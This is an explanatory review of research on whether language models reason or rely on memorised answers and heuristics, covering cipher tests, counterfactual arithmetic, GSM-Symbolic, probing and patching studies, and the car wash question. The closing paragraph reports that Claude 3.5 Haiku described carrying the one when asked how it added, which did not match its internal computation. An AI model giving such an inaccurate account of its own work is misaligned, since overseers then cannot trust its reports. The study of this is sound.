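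Testing three approaches on four models gave 12 comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, the only reliable gain came from breaking the goal into steps, which raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative. When GPT-5.4 was prompted to list conditions, its answers hardly changed if the requirement held, but the model gave the cautious answer 5 percentage points more often if it didn't.

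A fourth instruction told the models to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the prompt was unavailable. It lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely because the model gave the cautious answer much more often when it wasn't needed.

Instructing Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share of the 500 prompts it answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the basic scenarios with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall share rose because the model did much better on the versions without the requirement. The researchers tried only one wording of each instruction, so other wordings might work better.

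### Newer models and a famous question

No one appears to have published a test of models released since summer 2026 on the car wash question or CORE-100. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after the question had spread, still recommended walking in an online poll run by Opper, a company that provides access to many language models. In another Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. These polls are weak evidence because they record only one answer per model.

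Reasoning before answering may not help equally with everything a prompt leaves unsaid. *Large Decision Models* (2026) reports that it raised the accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, by 22 percentage points on WinoGrande, whose questions need everyday knowledge, such as that people eat cereal but drink a shake. On CB, which tests what a speaker's words imply, reasoning lowered the model's accuracy by 20 points. Reasoning made models read hedged statements too literally, for example by not accepting that someone who "seemed tongue-tied" couldn't speak.

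Any future retest of the original question has to account for how well known it has become. A Taiwanese news site had covered it by 13 February 2026 (柯, 2026, *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*), and many web pages now give the answer. A model trained on these pages could output *drive* without working out why, and a model with web search can look the answer up. In one poll by Opper, a reply justified driving by mentioning which models pass the test.

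Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could raise accuracy when the requirement holds, and argue that paired scoring partly corrects for it. A model that has only learned to associate car washes with driving will also recommend driving to someone who doesn't need to take the car, so its selectivity won't improve. Their original car wash scenario is not in CORE-100, because it failed validation even after a rewrite. They do not report which check it failed.

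### Could "walk" be a reasonable answer?

The question doesn't say where the car is. The user may have already left it at the car wash, or may want to walk over first to check the queue. Grice's account gives these readings some support, because people rarely ask a question whose answer is obvious to everyone. A cooperative listener might therefore look for a situation in which walking is a real option. The distance experiment can't rule out these readings, because a model that assumed the car was already there would treat the trip much like a trip for coffee.

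However, the reasons in many replies do not fit the reading that the car is already at the car wash. In Opper's poll, GPT-5.5's reason against driving was that it would waste fuel on a negligible trip. In the ChatGPT reply that 柯 describes, the reason was that the car might get dirty on the way. Both reasons make sense only if the car is at home and the user could drive it to the car wash.

In Opper's separate poll, *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 suggested walking over first to ask about prices and availability. That would make sense for someone planning two trips, but the user asked about washing the car.

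When Jo added the car's model, location and parking status to the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered correctly in only 30% of runs. Stating where the car is should remove most of the ambiguity, so uncertainty about its location explains at most part of Claude's failure.

Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for the mistakes on CORE-100, since the raters largely agreed on the answers. In one scenario, the choice is whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time.

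## When a familiar answer displaces the correct one

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) changed one word of an ordinary sentence and gave GPT-4 the new sentence in code, to see whether the model would change the word back. The correct decoding was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 got everything right except the last word, which it changed to *own*.

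This mistake links the claim about copying to the claim about heuristics. GPT-4 produced a common wording instead of the one the code required, though it did not reproduce a stored passage. In effect, it treated the more probable sentence as the right one. This heuristic often helps, for example when a model silently corrects a typing error, but it fails when the right answer is unusual.

McCoy and colleagues expected this because pretraining rewards a model for predicting probable text. They made three predictions, which should hold even for tasks with exactly one right answer:

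- Models do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity.
- They do better when the correct output is probable as text.
- They do somewhat better when the input is probable as text.

The predictions are about which cases are harder for a model. They do not imply that models cannot do the hard ones.

### How a probable answer can win

Bayes' rule shows how the heuristic could affect a task that has nothing to do with probability. For an input x and a possible output y,

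P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y)

The *prior*, P(y), is how probable the output is as text before the model takes the input into account. The *likelihood*, P(x | y), is how well the input fits that output. When the input is in code, only one sentence fits it exactly, so the likelihood alone should determine the answer. But a model that has learned the code imperfectly will also give some likelihood to sentences that almost fit.

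The experiment used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, *owl* becomes *bjy* and *own* becomes *bja*. Suppose a model has decoded everything up to "a bridge of their" and must now decode *bjy*. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Candidate | Likelihood of *bjy* | Prior | Likelihood × prior | Share of the total |
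|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 2% |
| own | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 98% |

The coded letters favour *owl* by 45 to 1, but the prior favours *own* by 2,000 to 1, so *own* is the more probable answer. If the model were better at the cipher and gave *own* a likelihood of 0.0001, *owl* would have a probability of 82%. If the likelihood of *own* were zero, the prior would make no difference. So the effect should shrink as a model gets better at a task. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models carry out this calculation, only that their answers should look as if they did.

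A later experiment tried to measure a prior by removing the evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. They treated the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities as a sum:

log-ratio = prior preference + evidence from the prompt + noise

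A random string supports no shift over any other, so the evidence term is zero and only the preference remains. A model without preferences would give each of the 26 shifts (including zero) a probability of about 4%, but all three models had clear favourites. Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may reflect the shift of 3 that Julius Caesar used. Llama 3.2 3B spread its preferences more evenly and gave more weight to large shifts. The models presumably saw similar web text about ciphers, so the frequency of each shift in that text probably doesn't fully explain their preferences.

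### Common and rare tasks

GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences with 82% accuracy for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but only 2% for a shift of 2. It reached at least 3% on only one other shift, 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. The three most common shifts in a large sample of web text are 1, 3 and 13.

The table shows this result alongside four other comparisons from McCoy and colleagues, all with the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

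| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Other version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculate a formula | 9/5 × x + 32 | 33% | 7/5 × x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

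The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last two rows show that GPT-4 did worse with reverse alphabetical order but not with numbers in descending order, so the difficulty isn't simply that sorting backwards is harder. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but mentions descending order slightly more often than ascending order. People probably find reverse alphabetical order harder too, since they learn the alphabet in one direction, so sensitivity to practice is not unique to models.

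GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in the web sample, so frequency doesn't fully explain its performance. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the type of document may matter, because shifts of 1 and 3 mostly appear in texts that explain how ciphers work.

### Common and rare answers

The researchers kept the shift at 13 and varied the sentences to test the effect of the answer's probability. They took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. A method that works letter by letter would do equally well on all three, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Its accuracy at putting the words of a reversed sentence back in order fell from 97% to 53%.

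The sentences with a single changed word are better evidence for the heuristic, because the hypothesis predicts which mistake the models will make. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct one. In one answer, GPT-4 changed a plan to collaborate with *otters* into one to collaborate with *others*.

With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could barely decode, some answers had almost nothing to do with the input. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The Bayesian account predicts such errors when the likelihood carries little information, because the answer then depends mostly on the prior. But a preference for common words can't explain why GPT-4 decoded *decision* as *decryption*, which is rarer but fits a prompt about ciphers. The prompt's own vocabulary can also lead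 the model to a wrong answer.

### Models trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable. It did almost as well on its worst set as GPT-4 had done on its best (51%), but it was still more accurate on the more probable sentences.

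OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps but reported how many tokens they took. On all four tasks where the researchers varied the answer's probability, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. Token counts can show a difference in difficulty even when accuracy is nearly the same. For instance, o1-preview made acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

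At the original difficulty, o1-preview had almost no advantage on common tasks over rare ones, but the advantage returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. In one harder test, all the words to be sorted began with the letter *i*, and o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. In another, it decoded ordinary sentences about equally well whether the letters had been shifted by 12 or 13 places, but it decoded improbable sentences less well with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13.

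No one appears to have repeated these experiments on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The closest later evidence comes from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. In December 2024, Musawi and Lu tested it on 25 English texts and 25 texts made of nonsense words (*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, 2025). The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when the prompt stated only the task and the shift.

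| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode into English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decode into nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encode nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the advantage of English to memorization, because the training data may include the coded forms of common words. This fits the encoding results, where English had an advantage only at the common shift of 3, but it fits the decoding results less well. The training data is unlikely to include many English words coded with a shift of 9, yet the model still decoded English about twice as often as nonsense. A preference for probable output would explain this, because favoring English words can correct a wrongly decoded letter. However, the samples are small, and a tokenizer may split nonsense words into more pieces, which could also make them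 harder.

GPT-4o often failed to apply a rule it had stated correctly. When Musawi and Lu asked it to write out the full table of letter substitutions before answering, all its valid tables were correct, but only 2% of its final answers were right for a shift of 9.

*CipherBank* (2025) reports that every model it tested often got names wrong when decoding two more complicated ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so these errors are consistent with models relying on probable text, but they could also occur because those ciphers are harder.

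### Three reasons for a drop

Many researchers have looked for the same problem by altering familiar questions and measuring how far accuracy falls. The fall can have at least three causes: the model may have memorized the original answer, it may have learned a procedure that works only for common cases, or the altered question may be harder for anyone.

Two more tests can separate these causes. One uses new problems of the common kind, such as an ordinary sum that is unlikely to appear in the training text. The other uses problems of a rare kind that take no more work than the common ones. The table shows the results to expect if only one cause is present.

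| Cause of the drop | New problems of the common kind | Equally demanding problems of a rare kind |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorized the answers | Fails | Fails |
| It learned the procedure only for common cases | Succeeds | Fails |
| The altered questions were harder for anyone | Succeeds | Succeeds |

GPT-4's results on ciphers fit the second row. It could decode new sentences with a shift of 3 but not with a shift of 2, even though a shift of 2 is no harder. For most tasks, it is less obvious whether two versions are equally hard, so researchers also need to see how people do on both.

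### Arithmetic in base 9

Adding 35 and 47 gives 82 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic. The steps are the same in base 9, except that we carry at nine instead of ten. Since 5 + 7 makes one nine and three units, we write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 83.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created 11 tasks of this kind, in which the usual rules change but the method stays the same. Other examples include running Python code with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of PaLM 2.

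A model might fail because it doesn't understand the new rule, so each task came with a simpler *comprehension check*. In base 9, for example, the model had to give the number after 18, which is 20. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

All the models did substantially worse under the changed rules. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks the models still did better than chance, and those that did better under the normal rules usually did better under the changed ones too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

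The main objection to this design is that the changed tasks may be harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Someone who knows a tune in one key may need the extra step of recalling it in that key before transposing it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They hypothesize that people could adapt to the new rules with enough time, but this does not provide a human baseline.

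Comparing bases partly controls for difficulty. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, but the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often. If difficulty were the main cause, we would expect the models to do worse in base 16, which needs six extra digits, than in base 11. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with chords on retuned guitars, doing best with drop D, a popular alternative tuning. Both results suggest that the models' procedures worked best in the conditions the models had seen most.

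The evidence that GPT-4 had memorized answers is weaker. As the numbers got longer, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which Wu and colleagues see as a sign that it had memorized base-10 sums. This is plausible for two-digit addition, which has only 8,100 possible pairs. But four-digit addition has 81 million, so it seems more likely that GPT-4 had learned a procedure that was well practised only in base 10.

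Solved examples in the prompt helped, but with up to 16 of them, GPT-4 was still substantially less accurate in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10.

### School maths with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of over 8,000 maths word problems for schoolchildren. Because it is public, a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They compared 25 models on the resulting 50 tests of 100 problems each.

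Most models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. New numbers usually change the answer, so a model that repeated the original answers would get almost every problem wrong. GPT-4o must therefore have solved most of the problems with a method that also works for new numbers.

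Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasize how much each model's score varied between the 50 tests. The gap between the best and worst score was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. They argue that the scores of a pupil who understood the maths would not vary this much.

But we should expect wide variation from any model that makes mistakes. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. The standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is

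√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Across 50 tests, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points. The calculation overstates the effect of chance if the model finds some templates easy and others nearly impossible. Still, gaps of 12 to 15 points are not good evidence of anything beyond ordinary errors.

The average drop is more informative. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the new scores, which could mean that some had seen the originals in training. But these aren't 25 independent results, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those problems were slightly easier than the new versions, every model would tend to score higher on them. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping the new numbers in similar ranges.

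Accuracy also fell when they added conditions to a problem. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The hardest version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. The cost is now

(10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30) × 0.75 = $18

This version takes more steps, so people would also make more mistakes on it. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, and they take this as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But they note that an added condition does not always add exactly one step, and a rule such as the discount requires the solver to finish the rest of the problem first. Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether the models' decline was unusually steep.

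### Irrelevant details and altered riddles

Another of their tests adds an irrelevant detail to an arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

Accuracy fell for every model on problems like this. The largest drop was over 65%, for Phi-3-mini, and o1-preview also declined significantly. Recalling a memorized answer can't explain 185, because the original problem has a different answer. A more likely explanation is that the models used every number in the question, a shortcut that works for most school problems because they rarely contain unneeded numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly suggest that the models' training examples contained only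 relevant information.

185 is the wrong answer to how many kiwis Oliver has, though the mention of small kiwis could make the problem harder for people too. As Grice argued, people expect the details in a question to matter, so a pupil might wonder why the problem mentions small kiwis and look for a way to use them.

The researchers also put eight solved examples in the prompt. For some models, accuracy hardly improved even when all eight were versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail. Other models, which had done worse on the ordinary problems, improved a lot. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current ones.

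Altered riddles use the same idea with a more specific prediction. In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. If a prompt leaves out the father's death and states that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model that still answers "his mother" is giving the stock answer in place of the one in the prompt. The sentence about the owl works similarly, because the researchers know in advance which familiar answer to look for.

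A model might also treat the change as a typing error and answer the original riddle. To rule this out, a test could put the same facts into a story that does not resemble the riddle. If the model answers correctly, the familiar wording probably caused the mistake. The prompt should also make clear that the change is deliberate. People should answer both versions too, since someone who reads quickly may also give the stock answer.

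### Tracing answers to training documents

All of these tests use a model's answers to infer what it learned. A more direct approach is to look for the training documents that contributed to an answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) did this for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It used influence functions, which estimate how an answer's probability would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training.

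For factual questions, the training documents that most influenced the models' answers often contained the answer, and these documents mostly differed from question to question. For simple maths problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answers or intermediate results. A document that influenced the answer to one problem tended to influence answers to others of the same type, and many of these documents showed how to solve such problems with a formula or code. This suggests that the models had learned procedures from the training text instead of storing the answers.

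The study examined 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text, a small part of the whole, so it may have missed some stored answers. But this sample often contained the answers to the factual questions, so its size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Influence functions are approximations, and the study covered only simple maths.

A learned procedure can still depend on what was common in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite Dziri and colleagues, who broke problems into networks of smaller calculations. Complete parts of these networks appeared in a model's training data much more often for problems it solved correctly than for problems it failed. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Razeghi and colleagues, which found that models did arithmetic better with numbers that appeared more often in their pretraining text.

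## What is found inside the models

Two programs can give the same answer to every question and still compute it differently, so testing their answers can't show which method each one uses. To add 47 and 85, one program might add column by column, carrying the one. Another might work out the last digit (2) and a range for the sum (125 to 134) separately, then output the only number that fits both.

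A rule that matches a model's output may not be the rule the model uses. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how well n-gram rules describe a model's predictions. Each rule looks at up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each one, ignores it, or replaces it with a wildcard. After *the tired dog*, for example, one rule counts which words followed that exact phrase in the training text, and another counts which words followed *the*, then any word, then *dog*.

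For each prediction, Nguyen chose from 378 rules the one whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The chosen rule's most probable next token matched the model's 78–79% of the time for a model with 160 million weights trained on TinyStories, and 68% of the time for one with 1.4 billion weights trained on Wikipedia.

These figures partly reflect hindsight, since the procedure picks a rule only after seeing the model's prediction. A single rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest recent sequence found in the training text, matched the TinyStories model's predictions 56.7% of the time. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, and thinks current models clearly go well beyond such rules, for instance when they write a long rhyming poem on request.

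### Probing and intervention

To find out which computation a model performs, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A model has a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. Layers also contain thousands of neurons, which each output a single number.

*Probing* means training a small classifier to read information from a model's activations, such as whether the answer to a sum is even. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain that information in some form, but the model may not use it. A powerful classifier might also compute it from simpler information that the activations contain.

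*Intervention* means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Researchers can ablate a neuron, which means setting its activation to zero or to its average value. They can also use activation patching, which replaces some of the activations for one prompt with those from another.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, patched activations from prompts like *21 + 17 =* into prompts like *226 − 68 =*. If the patched component matters, the right answer r (158) should become less probable and the other prompt's answer r′ (38) more probable. They measured the effect as

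E = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

where P is the probability before patching and P\* the probability after it. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The two terms are then 1 and 2, so E is 1.5. A component that makes no difference scores 0.

Interventions are better evidence than probes that a model uses a piece of information. But a patch that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the model may use the same information at another token or in another layer.

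### Arithmetic by many simple rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied four base models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were short calculations with two numbers up to 300, and the models had to give the answer immediately.

When Llama 3 8B answers an arithmetic prompt, a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the model then produce the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately only from layer 16 of 32 onward. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on these prompts.

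Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result ends in a certain digit or when both numbers are the same. A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. The researchers call the mechanism a *bag of heuristics* because each neuron contributes a little to the answer and none does the whole calculation.

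To see how such a set of neurons could compute 47 + 85, suppose it has three groups, each of which adds 6 to the score of every number that fits its pattern.

| Candidate | Between 120 and 150 | Ends in 2 | Multiple of 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 122 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 135 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 312 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 131 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

None of the groups needs the full sum. The last digits of 47 and 85 show that the sum ends in 2, and their rough sizes give its range. Dividing 47 and 85 by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 1, which add up to 3, so the sum is a multiple of 3.

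A model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A number that scores 6 higher than another is about 400 times as probable. Of the numbers from 0 to 999, only 132 fits all three patterns and 44 others fit two, so 132 gets a probability of about 90%. Without the third group, 122, 132 and 142 would each get about 30%.

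The real ablations gave similar results. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on calculations that fit the pattern, and fell less on others. Removing neurons for all the patterns that a given calculation fits reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined, while removing as many randomly chosen heuristic neurons had a much smaller effect.

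These results are good evidence that the models had not simply stored the answers, because each neuron contributes to many different calculations. They also help explain the models' mistakes. The calculations that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons for the wrong ones raised the score of the right answer slightly less. Some neurons also failed to respond to calculations that fit their pattern.

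However, Nikankin and colleagues found the patterns by looking at the neurons, so they may have missed less obvious ones. All four models also treat a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to use the methods taught in school. The researchers point out that a model that processes numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Numbers and units

To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model has to take both the numbers and the units into account. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on such questions. For numbers r₁ and r₂ with units of size s₁ and s₂, the first quantity is larger if this margin is positive:

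margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

110 cm has the larger number, but 1.2 m has the larger unit. In base-10 logarithms, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2. These add up to a margin of −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. All the models were less accurate when the margin was close to zero.

The researchers then checked which information best predicts how strongly a model prefers one answer. The table shows what share of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each set of predictors explained for metric lengths. In the close pairs, the margin is at most 0.2, so one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

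| Predictors | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths converted to a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Number and unit differences, with their sizes | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Number and unit differences, direction only | 0.817 | 0.763 |

For close pairs, the model's preference depended mostly on which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit, and little on the exact sizes of those differences. But when both lengths have the same unit, the side with the larger number is the right answer, so any such pairs would raise the last figure without showing that the method is faulty.

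An intervention supported the idea that the model handles numbers and units separately. The researchers took the part of one prompt's activations that represents the number difference and the part of another's that represents the unit difference, and inserted both into the activations for a third prompt. The output followed the combination of the two differences more reliably than it followed the converted lengths in a similar test.

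Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a simple comparison rule that disagrees with the correct rule for at least one pair of quantities. "Choose the larger number" and "choose the larger unit" are both heuristics by this definition. They caution that their methods do not uniquely identify the model's computation, since a different mechanism could produce the same results.

The main experiments cover models that answer immediately. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, often converted the units explicitly and correctly in its output before answering.

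### Requirements represented but not used

A model may also represent information that should decide its answer but fail to use it. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B for representations of unstated requirements, such as the need to have the car at the car wash. They used 100 everyday scenarios, each with one version in which the requirement holds and one in which it doesn't.

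A probe told the two versions apart with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B (chance is 50%). But when the requirement held, both models answered correctly only about 76% of the time. The strength of the probe's signal also correlated only weakly with how much a model preferred the right answer (0.13 and 0.22).

The researchers then wrote a version of each prompt that stated the requirement, and patched the activations from its last token into the model's run on the original prompt. The table shows the log probability of the right answer minus that of the tempting one, averaged over the prompts.

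| Model | Does the requirement hold? | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 1.40 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 1.66 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In Qwen3-14B, patching multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 590 when the requirement held, and had a much smaller effect when it didn't. Patching had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode the requirement but often fail to use it to choose an answer.

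The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but incomplete. The probe may have detected wording typical of the rewritten versions. In GPT-OSS-20B, it already reached 87.5% at layer 4, which would be unsurprising if the wording were enough. The patched activations came from prompts that stated the requirement, so they show that Qwen3-14B can use a stated requirement, but not that the same information was already present and unused when the prompt left it out.

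The lack of an effect in GPT-OSS-20B is hard to interpret too. Stating the requirement in the prompt raised this model's accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%, so the information must affect the answer. The patch changed only one token in one layer and probably missed where the model carries that information. The paper mentions a control that shuffles the source prompts but gives no results for it. It also lists an accuracy of −2% in another experiment, which is impossible, so its numbers need an independent check.

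### Evidence for internal models

Other studies have found representations that go beyond simple cues. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

A probe could read the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate below 2%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so its accuracy on the trained model came partly from what the model had learned. The researchers then changed the activations as if a disc on the board had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. The model must therefore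 have used its representation of the board to choose moves.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for a similar representation in a model that writes short programs to steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed where the robot started and finished, but not what happened in between. As the model wrote a program, a probe could extract intermediate facts, such as which way the robot was facing, from its activations. To check that the probe was not interpreting the commands itself, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings and trained new probes to extract the facts that would hold under those meanings. These probes did worse, which suggests that the model's activations reflected the commands' original meanings.

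Both models were small and trained on artificial data. Researchers at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They found that the model formed an intermediate representation of Texas when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing it with the representation of California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. A model that had only stored a link between Dallas and Austin would not respond this way.

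They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time. Their method relies on a simplified copy of the model, and they report that it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

A model may predict a system well without having learned the laws behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it accurately predicted where the planets would go next, then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to predict the gravitational forces. If the model had already learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. But its force predictions were inaccurate. The formulas that best fit them made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar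 systems to another.

This is good evidence that accurate predictions don't require the law of gravity. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and a model could likewise learn the shapes of orbits without representing forces. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent the law at all, because the model may represent it in a form that fine-tuning fails to use.

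Vafa and colleagues also found that models trained on Othello tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Distinguishing such boards does not help a model that only has to predict legal moves. This qualifies the earlier Othello results without overturning them, since a probe can find the full board in the activations even if the model mainly relies on the parts that affect the next move.

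Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that Othello-GPT predicts legal moves by combining many heuristics. Even a good representation of the board may therefore be computed with simple rules, so an internal model and a bag of heuristics are not always rival explanations.

### When heuristics add up to an algorithm

Many heuristics can combine into an exact method. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found respond to remainders, including those after division by 7, 11 and 13. Because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, no two numbers from 0 to 1,000 have the same three remainders. For 132, the remainders are 6, 0 and 2, and the next number that shares them is 1,133. If the neurons for these remainders were always accurate, they could together identify every answer in this range without carrying digits.

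The unit comparisons show the same thing. Choosing the larger number and choosing the larger unit are both heuristics, but adding the number difference to the unit difference gives the exact margin and so always gives the right answer. The intervention by Sasaki and colleagues therefore fits a heuristic no better than it fits an exact algorithm that handles numbers and units separately. The evidence for heuristics comes mainly from the model's preferences in the close pairs.

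Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add in a similar way. For 36 + 59, the Anthropic researchers found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Together, these determine the sum exactly if the estimate narrows it to ten consecutive numbers. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, so its explanation was not a reliable guide to its computation.

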